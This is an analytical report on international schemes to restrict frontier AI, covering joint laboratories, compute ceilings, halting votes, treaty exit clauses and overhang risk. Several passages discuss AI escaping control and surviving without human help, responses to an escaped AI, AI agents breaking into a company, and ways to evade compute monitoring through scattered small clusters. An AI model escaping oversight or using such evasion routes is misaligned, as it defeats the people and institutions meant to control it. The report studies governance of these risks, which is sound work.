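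MAGIC would first try to build provably safe models about as capable as the best of 2023. It would move on to stronger models slowly, and only after succeeding with these. If its researchers couldn't prove that a model was safe, they would stop building until new evidence or a breakthrough justified another attempt.

The facility's computers would have no connection to the internet. Researchers would work in separate groups, accept monitoring of their private lives and face prison for revealing secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral location such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. A small host would have less use for a stolen model than a superpower, but it would struggle to stop a superpower from taking the facility. A network of fewer than ten laboratories would allow more scientific variety, though it would be harder to guard.

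Every country could join MAGIC and share in its discoveries, but only selected scientists would do the most sensitive research. Hausenloy and colleagues don't say how the members would vote, and they deliberately leave aside whether governments would accept the plan.

A more detailed 2026 proposal would create an international organisation to control compute. It would gather most of the world's frontier compute, for inference as well as training, at a few monitored sites. The organisation would have a strong executive modelled on that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries created soon after the Second World War to manage the industries they had needed to fight each other. Governments would oversee the executive, and a parliament could dismiss it. Members would get compute based partly on population and need, and would regain control of more of it as trust grew.

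| | Baruch Plan | MAGIC | Compute organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it would control | Uranium, dangerous plants and research on explosives | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Most frontier compute |
| Members | Countries that joined the treaty | Open to all countries | Willing countries, ideally including the US and China |
| Voting | No veto to protect violators | Unspecified | More votes needed for harsher penalties |
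| Security | Plants spread around the world | One isolated site, or a few | A few monitored sites far from cities |
| Who could halt work | The Authority | The consortium, if it couldn't prove safety | The executive, or a large minority of members |

Some plans would give the United States more control. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, a satellite consortium founded in 1964 in which the United States began with 61% of the votes. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to the chip supply chain. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, and their votes would depend on how much they had invested. If the United States supplied 60% of the money, it could win every simple majority vote alone, but it would need partners with another 7% to win votes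 that required two thirds.

According to *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, China would be welcome to join this project. But it would be a minority shareholder in a body the United States dominated, which is close to the position the Soviet Union refused in 1946. OpenAI has supported a looser, US-led global body for AI standards and oversight that China would join, as The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) reported in May.

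### Would the body ever refuse?

Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can yet build superintelligence safely, and they oppose a joint laboratory. In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, another page that accompanies their book, they worry that its directors would see approving research as their job. Scientists would keep promising cures and wealth, and the directors would have to turn down thousands of proposals over several decades. Even if each dangerous proposal had only a 0.1% chance of being approved, the directors would have a 63% chance of approving at least one out of a thousand.

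They give two examples of people who found it hard to keep saying no. After three earlier attempts, operators at Chernobyl went ahead with the safety test that destroyed the reactor, and NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* on its fatal flight after three delays.

Two disasters can't show how often officials give in to pressure, and many people accuse nuclear regulators of being too strict. But the people in charge at Chernobyl and NASA ran the projects themselves, as MAGIC's directors would. The smallpox arrangement also supports the concern, since governments keep putting off destroying the virus.

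The proposal for a compute organisation tries to prevent this by splitting control. Member governments could order a pause against the executive's wishes, and about 30% of them could switch off the chips remotely. The choice of threshold matters a great deal. Suppose there are ten members, each with a 30% chance of recognising a real danger and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm, and that they judge independently:

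| Votes needed to halt | Chance of halting dangerous work | Chance of halting safe work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 97% | 65% |
| 3 of 10 | 62% | 7% |
| 6 of 10 | 5% | Under 0.1% |

In this example, a majority vote would almost never stop dangerous work, while letting any single member block a project could stop nearly everything. Letting a large minority block it seems a reasonable compromise, though members who relied on the same experts would often make the same mistakes.

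No voting rule can help if no member recognises the danger, which is roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Carlsmith is more optimistic than they are about safety research, especially if AI systems do much of it, and he thinks a restriction with no way to approve anything is less likely to win support. If he is right, a joint laboratory makes sense, but otherwise a plain ban on further development would be safer.

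### Power over everyone else's AI

Whoever controlled the world's only advanced AI might gain overwhelming military and economic power. *Taking control* (2023) proposes that MAGIC both do the research and stop illegal AI development elsewhere, which would increase that power. Carlsmith's most prominent worry about restraint is that it could concentrate power, especially if one country or coalition used AI-powered military dominance to impose restraint on others.

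He says that unrestrained development could also concentrate power in a company or government that pulled ahead, and that a slower pace would give societies time to strengthen their checks and balances. To reduce the danger from a joint body, he suggests several independent institutions, powers that expire and transparency requirements. For example, one institution could guard the weights, another could approve each use, and member states could keep the off-switch, so that none of them could use the model alone. This would protect the members much less if one country had appointed most of the people in all three.

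Restrictions could also favour the companies that are already ahead. Published rules and a right of appeal would help, because a smaller company could see which standard it had to meet and challenge a refusal before independent judges. Anthropic had little chance to do either before the June order shut down its models. A model under appeal would have to stay off, since a wrongful release might be impossible to reverse. But these protections only help if several developers can get a licence, which they couldn't if the law reserved all frontier work for MAGIC.

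### Watching researchers

Opponents also fear police-state surveillance. Guarding a laboratory and counting chips would affect relatively few people. But Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to be highly confident that nobody anywhere was secretly improving AI methods "quickly becomes extremely scary", even if AI systems did some of the monitoring in ways that protected privacy. He therefore finds controls on chips much less frightening than controls on research.

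Published rules could limit what investigators may search for, and an appeal court could protect researchers they wrongly accused. It would also help if the people who collected the information had no authority over licences or punishments. Even with these safeguards, a thorough search for secret research would be intrusive, so governments would have to accept either more surveillance or more hidden research. The more cautious choice depends on whether they fear an abusive state or an illegal AI more.

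### What a year of delay costs

About sixty million people die each year, and some of them might live if safe superintelligence arrived sooner. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis in which Nick Bostrom asks how long people alive today should be willing to wait. Suppose that AI built now has a probability P of killing everyone, that waiting a year lowers this by f, and that a person has a probability d of dying from something else during the year. If safe superintelligence would end all other causes of death, waiting improves the person's chance of survival when

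(1 − d) × (1 − P + f) > 1 − P.

Carlsmith puts d at 0.75%, which is sixty million deaths a year among eight billion people. Bostrom uses 2.5%, assuming people have forty years left on average. The same formula works for humanity as a whole if d is the yearly chance of another catastrophe that ends its future, such as an engineered pandemic. Carlsmith puts that chance at about 0.1%.

| Yearly risk from other causes | Fall in AI risk that justifies waiting, if P is 20% | If P is 80% |
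|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (humanity) | 0.08 points | 0.02 points |
| 0.75% (individual, Carlsmith) | 0.6 points | 0.15 points |
| 2.5% (individual, Bostrom) | 2.1 points | 0.5 points |

Carlsmith thinks safety researchers could easily achieve the smaller improvements for at least a few years, while the easiest problems remain unsolved. Bostrom's figures support a shorter delay, of a few years at most. Carlsmith considers Bostrom's death rate too high and gives much more weight to future generations. Bostrom's model also assumes that superintelligence would end every other cause of death, which strengthens the case for haste.

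But the same arithmetic counts against restricting AI until someone can prove it safe. If the risk from AI were only 1%, a person with a 0.75% chance of dying each year would lose by waiting more than about sixteen months, even if the wait removed the risk completely. For humanity as a whole, the limit would be about ten years. Carlsmith also warns that the other risks might grow during a delay, for instance if existing AI helped people make pathogens.

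He also worries that democracies would lose their lead to authoritarian states, either because they regulated only themselves or because a joint body shared their methods with everyone. He still thinks governments should work hard to be able to restrain AI when safety requires it. But he accepts that a particular restriction could do more harm than good even while AI still posed a substantial risk.

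How much people lose by waiting depends partly on what they can use in the meantime. Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC's first products to be scientific and medical discoveries from narrow systems, which it could share with every member at almost no extra cost. Carlsmith suspects that safer kinds of AI will provide less of what people want than their supporters hope. Access would matter most to poorer countries, which have little chance of building such systems themselves. Quotas based on population would give them a right to some of the compute. Under Forethought's plan, they would receive benefits if they stayed in good standing, but would have few votes on what good standing meant.

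## How long the restriction could last and how it would end

A ceiling on training compute can work only for a limited time, even if everyone obeys it, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed to train a dangerous model. Members of an agreement would also have to decide when to relax the ceiling, and progress might then resume faster than before.

### When a training ceiling stops working

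Suppose a dangerous model needs 5 × 10²⁶ operations today. That is Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, and the real requirement could be much higher or lower. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets its ceiling at 10²⁴, so the gap is a factor of 500. If the compute needed falls r-fold each year, the gap closes after

years = ln(500) ÷ ln(r).

Limits on research would stretch this out. If they halved the pace, a fall that now takes one year would take two.

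| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until 10²⁴ is enough | If research limits halve the pace | If they cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 9.0 | 18 | 90 |
| 3-fold | 5.7 | 11 | 57 |
| 6-fold | 3.5 | 7 | 35 |
| 16-fold | 2.2 | 4.5 | 22 |
| 60-fold | 1.5 | 3 | 15 |

How long the ceiling lasts depends more on the rate than on the size of the gap. If a dangerous model needed ten times as much compute, the ceiling would last about two years longer at the 3-fold rate but only seven months longer at the 60-fold rate.

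Barnett points out that small clusters outside the monitoring system eventually become dangerous too. The Scher treaty would leave clusters of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored, and sixteen of these chips can perform about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year. At the 3-fold rate, that would be enough to train a dangerous model after about seven years. At the 6-fold rate it would take a little over four years, and at the 60-fold rate less than two. Governments could lower the limits, but they would then have to monitor many more ordinary computers.

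Cheaper hardware adds to the problem. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports that the amount of compute a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold each year for six decades. If the trend continued, the computing power of sixteen H100s would fall in price from $500,000 in 2025 to about $9,000 in 2035, and many more people could afford an unmonitored cluster.

### Why the estimates range from 2-fold to 60-fold

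The 3-fold rate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covered models from 2012 to 2023 and looked only at pretraining. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two other estimates, of about 3-fold and 4-fold, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2-fold to 6-fold.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models that took different tests on a single scale of capability, then compares their scores with their training compute and release dates. Its central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 6-fold each year. For only the models with the most efficient methods, the estimate is 9-fold, with a range from 3 to 40.

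The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It fits a trend to the most compute-efficient models of 2023–2025, counts improvements made after pretraining, and estimates progress of 16-fold to 60-fold a year. Some of this apparent progress may come from developers tuning their models to the tests. The estimate also measures how little compute followers need to match a capability that another developer has already reached, and followers can learn from the leader or copy its model's answers. If a restriction prevented the first dangerous model, nobody would have one to copy, so 60-fold is probably too pessimistic then. The figure would be more relevant if a developer had already built such a model and kept it in a restricted environment.

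All these rates are uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change an estimate by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that better training data may explain most of the progress. If so, a ban on research into new methods would miss the main cause unless it also covered work on data.

### Would a ceiling slow research by itself?

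A limit on training compute might slow algorithmic progress, because some discoveries help only at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that two changes could account for most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023. Developers switched from an older kind of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and they found a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Both changes save more compute in larger training runs. Since the largest runs were growing about fourfold a year, part of the apparent progress in algorithms may have come from the growth in compute. Developers who had to stay below 10²⁴ operations would gain less from such ideas.

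Researchers also need compute to find out which ideas work. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most clever improvements would never have happened if compute had stayed expensive, because nobody could have afforded the trial and error. But many new methods take only a handful of chips to develop, so a ceiling on compute would still allow plenty of research. Barnett thinks governments would probably need to limit research directly to restrain AI for more than a few months.

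AI that does AI research would shorten the restriction. If it doubled the pace of progress, a 3-fold yearly fall in the compute needed would become 9-fold, and the ceiling would last 2.8 years instead of 5.7. Interviews with researchers would also reveal much less if software did most of the research. Developers can already make some models more capable by letting them reason for longer, which a limit on training doesn't prevent. Barnett notes that this might still be manageable if dangerous results required so much compute that only large, monitored clusters could produce them.

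### Many small sites and untracked chips

Chips in an ordinary training run have to exchange results constantly, but newer methods let each cluster take many steps on its own before sharing its results, so an ordinary long-distance connection can be enough. Someone could use these methods to join many small clusters that are each legal.

At today's requirement of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a one-year training run would take about 2,500 clusters of sixteen H100s. These would cost over a billion dollars, and so many purchases would be hard to hide. But if the computation needed falls 3-fold each year, 92 clusters would be enough after three years, at a cost of about $46 million in 2025 prices. This assumes that the clusters lose no efficiency by being far apart, which is generous to anyone evading the restriction. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, reducing their permitted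 size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a competent group might disguise it. Leading AI companies and smaller groups still publish research on training across distant clusters.

The supply of untracked chips could grow as well. Governments that expect a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, and the number of AI chips in smaller countries is rising quickly. Barnett recommends that chip makers sell less to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centres. He also wants new chips to work only while their location is regularly verified, and chipmaking machines to go only to countries likely to accept inspections. He is less worried about a new way of making chips, because past manufacturing processes took decades to mature.

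### Open-weight models are a few months behind

How long a restriction on closed models alone could last depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several measurements of this delay, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published its own for cyberattacks.

| Test | How far open-weight models lag | Published |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | About 3 months | October 2025 |
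| General capability (Epoch AI) | 4 months | May 2026 |
| Cyber (AISI) | 4–7 months | July 2026 |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | About 7 months | September 2026 |
| Cyber (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months | October 2026 |

It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that its cyber gap had narrowed to four months, from a previous six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, but Epoch AI's general gap widened slightly. Public tests may also understate the gap. *How far behind are open models* finds that it is almost twice as large on private tests, which would turn four months into nearly eight. However, private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them sometimes reach open models through outside services that may make the models perform worse.

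If a government confined only closed models, anyone could probably download a comparable model four to eight months later. Home users might wait longer, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on consumer chips took up to a year to match the frontier.

A lag of a few months can still be useful. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can repair their systems before attackers get similar models. Defenders would have to be quick. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox's published security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 per attack.

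Current rules don't close this gap. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary review of cyber risks covers certain closed models and apparently no open ones. Open models have supporters, including the head of Hugging Face, who points out that his company used one to protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. But these defensive uses don't make a restriction on closed models alone last longer.

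The restriction would change how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Open-weight developers that train their models on a closed model's answers would fall further behind if only a few dozen customers could use it. But if closed developers stopped improving their models, open-weight developers would eventually catch up.

### What governments could still undo

Barnett lists fifteen ways in which governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, and judges how hard each would be to reverse:

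| Reversal | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Methods have kept improving; a new approach needs far less training compute; somebody has trained a catastrophically dangerous model; somebody has released one; an AI that can survive without human help has escaped control |
| Difficult | Existing chips are too widely scattered to find; nobody can track new production; training across small sites works well; research limits have failed; society depends on AI; the US and China no longer dominate AI, or are at war |
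| Possible | Chip owners have learned to trick the monitors; AI companies are blocking restrictions; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules |

Most of the reversible failures are political, while the nearly irreversible ones involve knowledge or software that people can copy. A government that waits for voters and rivals to support a restriction may therefore get their support too late. Barnett mentions a RAND study of possible responses to an escaped AI that was spreading. They included setting off electromagnetic pulses with high-altitude explosions and shutting down the global internet, and even these might fail.

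He adds that nobody knows where the points of no return are, so governments should act early. Taken alone, this argument would justify restrictions at almost any date, because nobody could ever show that they were too early. The argument is more convincing for the steps he recommends now, which are for governments to track chips, require companies to report their models' capabilities, and develop monitoring devices. These steps would cost far less than a halt and would be useful even if a halt never became necessary.

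### How earlier agreements let members leave

An agreement can also end on purpose. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined the exit clauses of eight arms-control and environmental agreements:

| Agreement | Planned length | Notice before leaving | Who gave notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least 14 years | 2 years | Japan |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, later unlimited | 3 months | North Korea |
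| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | 6 months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | 3 months | Nobody |
| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol (1985, 1987) | Unlimited | 1 year | Nobody |
| START, on long-range nuclear weapons (1991) | 15 years | 6 months | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement on climate (2015) | Unlimited | 1 year | United States, twice |
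| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | 1 year | Nobody |

(Finke gives six months' notice for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its text requires three.)

None of the eight agreements describes the conditions under which it would end because it had achieved its purpose. Their provisions for ending mostly cover how an unhappy member can leave. Several arms treaties let a member withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, and each member decides for itself whether that has happened. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave the missile defence treaty, citing threats from terrorists and rogue states.

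The treaties with no withdrawals in the last column may not have restrained their members much, because members that can cheat, or that have nothing to give up, have little reason to leave. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention while violating it, and no country with nuclear weapons has joined the 2017 treaty banning them.

Leaving out an exit clause would not fully bind the members either. Under international treaty law, a member usually can't leave a treaty that has no exit clause, but it sometimes can after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. Finke thinks a likely example would be a country outside the treaty suddenly gaining a real chance of overtaking the members.

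### A five-year term and four months' notice

Finke wants an AI agreement to state in advance what would allow its members to raise the compute ceiling. He judges possible conditions by four criteria. A condition should accurately show whether the danger has fallen, it should be easy to verify, it should leave states enough sovereignty, and it should have worked in earlier treaties. He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. These are some of his ratings:

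| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date passes | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A member cites extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| States create a joint AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety measures improve enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

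If the restriction ended on a fixed date, it would end whether or not AI had become safer, and companies could spend the last year preparing to race. If it ended when a condition was met, someone who wanted to keep the limits could stage incidents so that it wasn't met. If the condition required a particular state to join a joint project, that state could prolong the agreement by staying out.

Better safety measures would be the most accurate condition for ending the restriction, but negotiators don't know how to define "good enough". Finke describes a system that was tested for about 3,000 hours without any tester getting harmful answers on all ten test cases. When its makers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. An agreement that had accepted the first result would have relaxed its limits too early.

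He therefore recommends postponing the definition. The ceiling would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out conditions for relaxing it. These would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. The members would then have to agree on the conditions. If they couldn't, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The idea comes from the Vienna Convention, whose members agreed to study the ozone problem before they knew what limits to set. Finke would impose limits from the start, however, because AI moves much faster than ozone loss.

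A fixed ceiling might not last the full five years. If the compute needed for a dangerous model fell 3-fold each year, it would drop from 5 × 10²⁶ to about 2 × 10²⁴ operations by the end of the term, only twice the Scher treaty's ceiling. If it fell 6-fold each year, it would drop below the ceiling a year and a half before the term ended. The members would therefore need to limit research or lower the ceiling during the term, and the new organisation would need the power to propose these changes. The end of the term is also risky, because a government that wanted to race could refuse every set of conditions and then vote against an extension.

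Under Finke's plan, a member could leave early after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He has in mind an outside country getting enough chips to train a model at the ceiling and starting to build a data centre. Developers plan to take at least a year to build the largest data centres, but a smaller frontier facility has been built in about four months. A longer notice period could therefore keep members bound by the restriction while the outsider overtook them. Four months is less notice than about 70% of 86 other international agreements require.

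The notice period also leaves little time for diplomacy. A training run like Astra's can take longer than that, so once one major power gave notice, the others would have to start preparing their own almost immediately. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country could realistically build frontier AI. Leaving it out would be reasonable if the United States, China and the countries that make chips all joined.

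### Would unused chips cause a jump?

Some opponents of a pause fear a compute overhang. Factories would keep making chips during the pause, and developers could use all of them at once when it ended. Progress might then be so fast that nobody could test one model before the next arrived.

The possible jump depends on investment. If spending on chips stayed level for five years while the hardware improved by a factor of 1.5 a year, developers would end up with about 7.6 times as much compute for the same money. The compute used for the largest training runs has lately grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by about 3,000, but most of the growth comes from rising investment, which a training ban would discourage.

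*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a shorter pause by one developer. The scenario begins when AI can do all software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at nearly every intellectual task. At full speed, this progress takes eighteen months and carries a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. AI researchers give much lower risks in surveys. In the scenario, compute doubles every six months whether or not the developer pauses.

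In the model, danger comes from running the current AI and from each step to a stronger one. Research on safety reduces both. The monthly danger is

(danger of running the model + danger per step × speed) × e^(−safety knowledge).

If safety research achieves nothing, a year's pause at the start still lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points. The early model is fairly safe to run while the developer waits, and the extra compute then lets the developer pass through the dangerous later stages more quickly. Under the same assumption, a pause that begins after about month thirteen raises the risk, because the developer spends the year running a much more dangerous model.

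If safety research works as well as Gan assumes, when a pause starts matters less than whether the developer uses it for that research. A developer that pauses at the start, moves its research chips to safety work, and afterwards advances no faster than originally planned cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. Waiting is better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and early findings become outdated. When Gan assumes that productivity triples and half the early knowledge becomes outdated, the best pause starts in the tenth month and leaves a 27% risk, only slightly lower than the 30% left by an immediate pause.

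The benefit of catching up quickly depends on how danger varies with speed. Suppose a developer takes two months over a step. Running the AI adds 0.05 of danger a month, and the step itself adds 0.1 in all, for a total of 0.2. If the developer takes one month instead, and the step's danger per month is proportional to speed, the step still adds 0.1 and the total falls to 0.15. But if the step's danger per month grows with the square of the speed, because people have less time to notice problems, the step adds 0.2 and the total rises to 0.25. Gan assumes the relationship is proportional and acknowledges that a steeper one would make the overhang dangerous. He also leaves out rivals, so his model is little help in predicting what would happen if several states all resumed at once after ten years.

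History has few examples of such jumps. The closest match among several hundred graphs of technological progress is the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and didn't really resume until 1963, when drivers began to use jet engines and broke the record repeatedly for two years. Even then, the record didn't quite reach its old trend. Optical cables also improved quickly after a delay, but technical problems, rather than a ban, caused that delay.

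Such jumps are rare because governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules, and because investors and skilled workers leave a field that might stay closed. The industries that supply the field also slow down when they lose a major customer. Whether this would happen with AI depends on the kind of restriction. Jet engines improved during the gap in speed records because aircraft makers wanted them. Similarly, if a restriction let people keep using existing models, demand for inference could support the chip industry. A jump would therefore be more likely under the Scher treaty than under the hardwired pause, which would replace chips that can train models with chips that can't.

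Members could reduce the risk by raising the ceiling slowly, as Finke proposes. If it rose threefold a year from 10²⁴ operations, it would reach 5 × 10²⁶ in 5.7 years, and the members could stop raising it if a new model behaved badly. This works only if they relax the agreement together. If one major power gave notice of withdrawal and the rest followed, all the chips could be free for training four months later.
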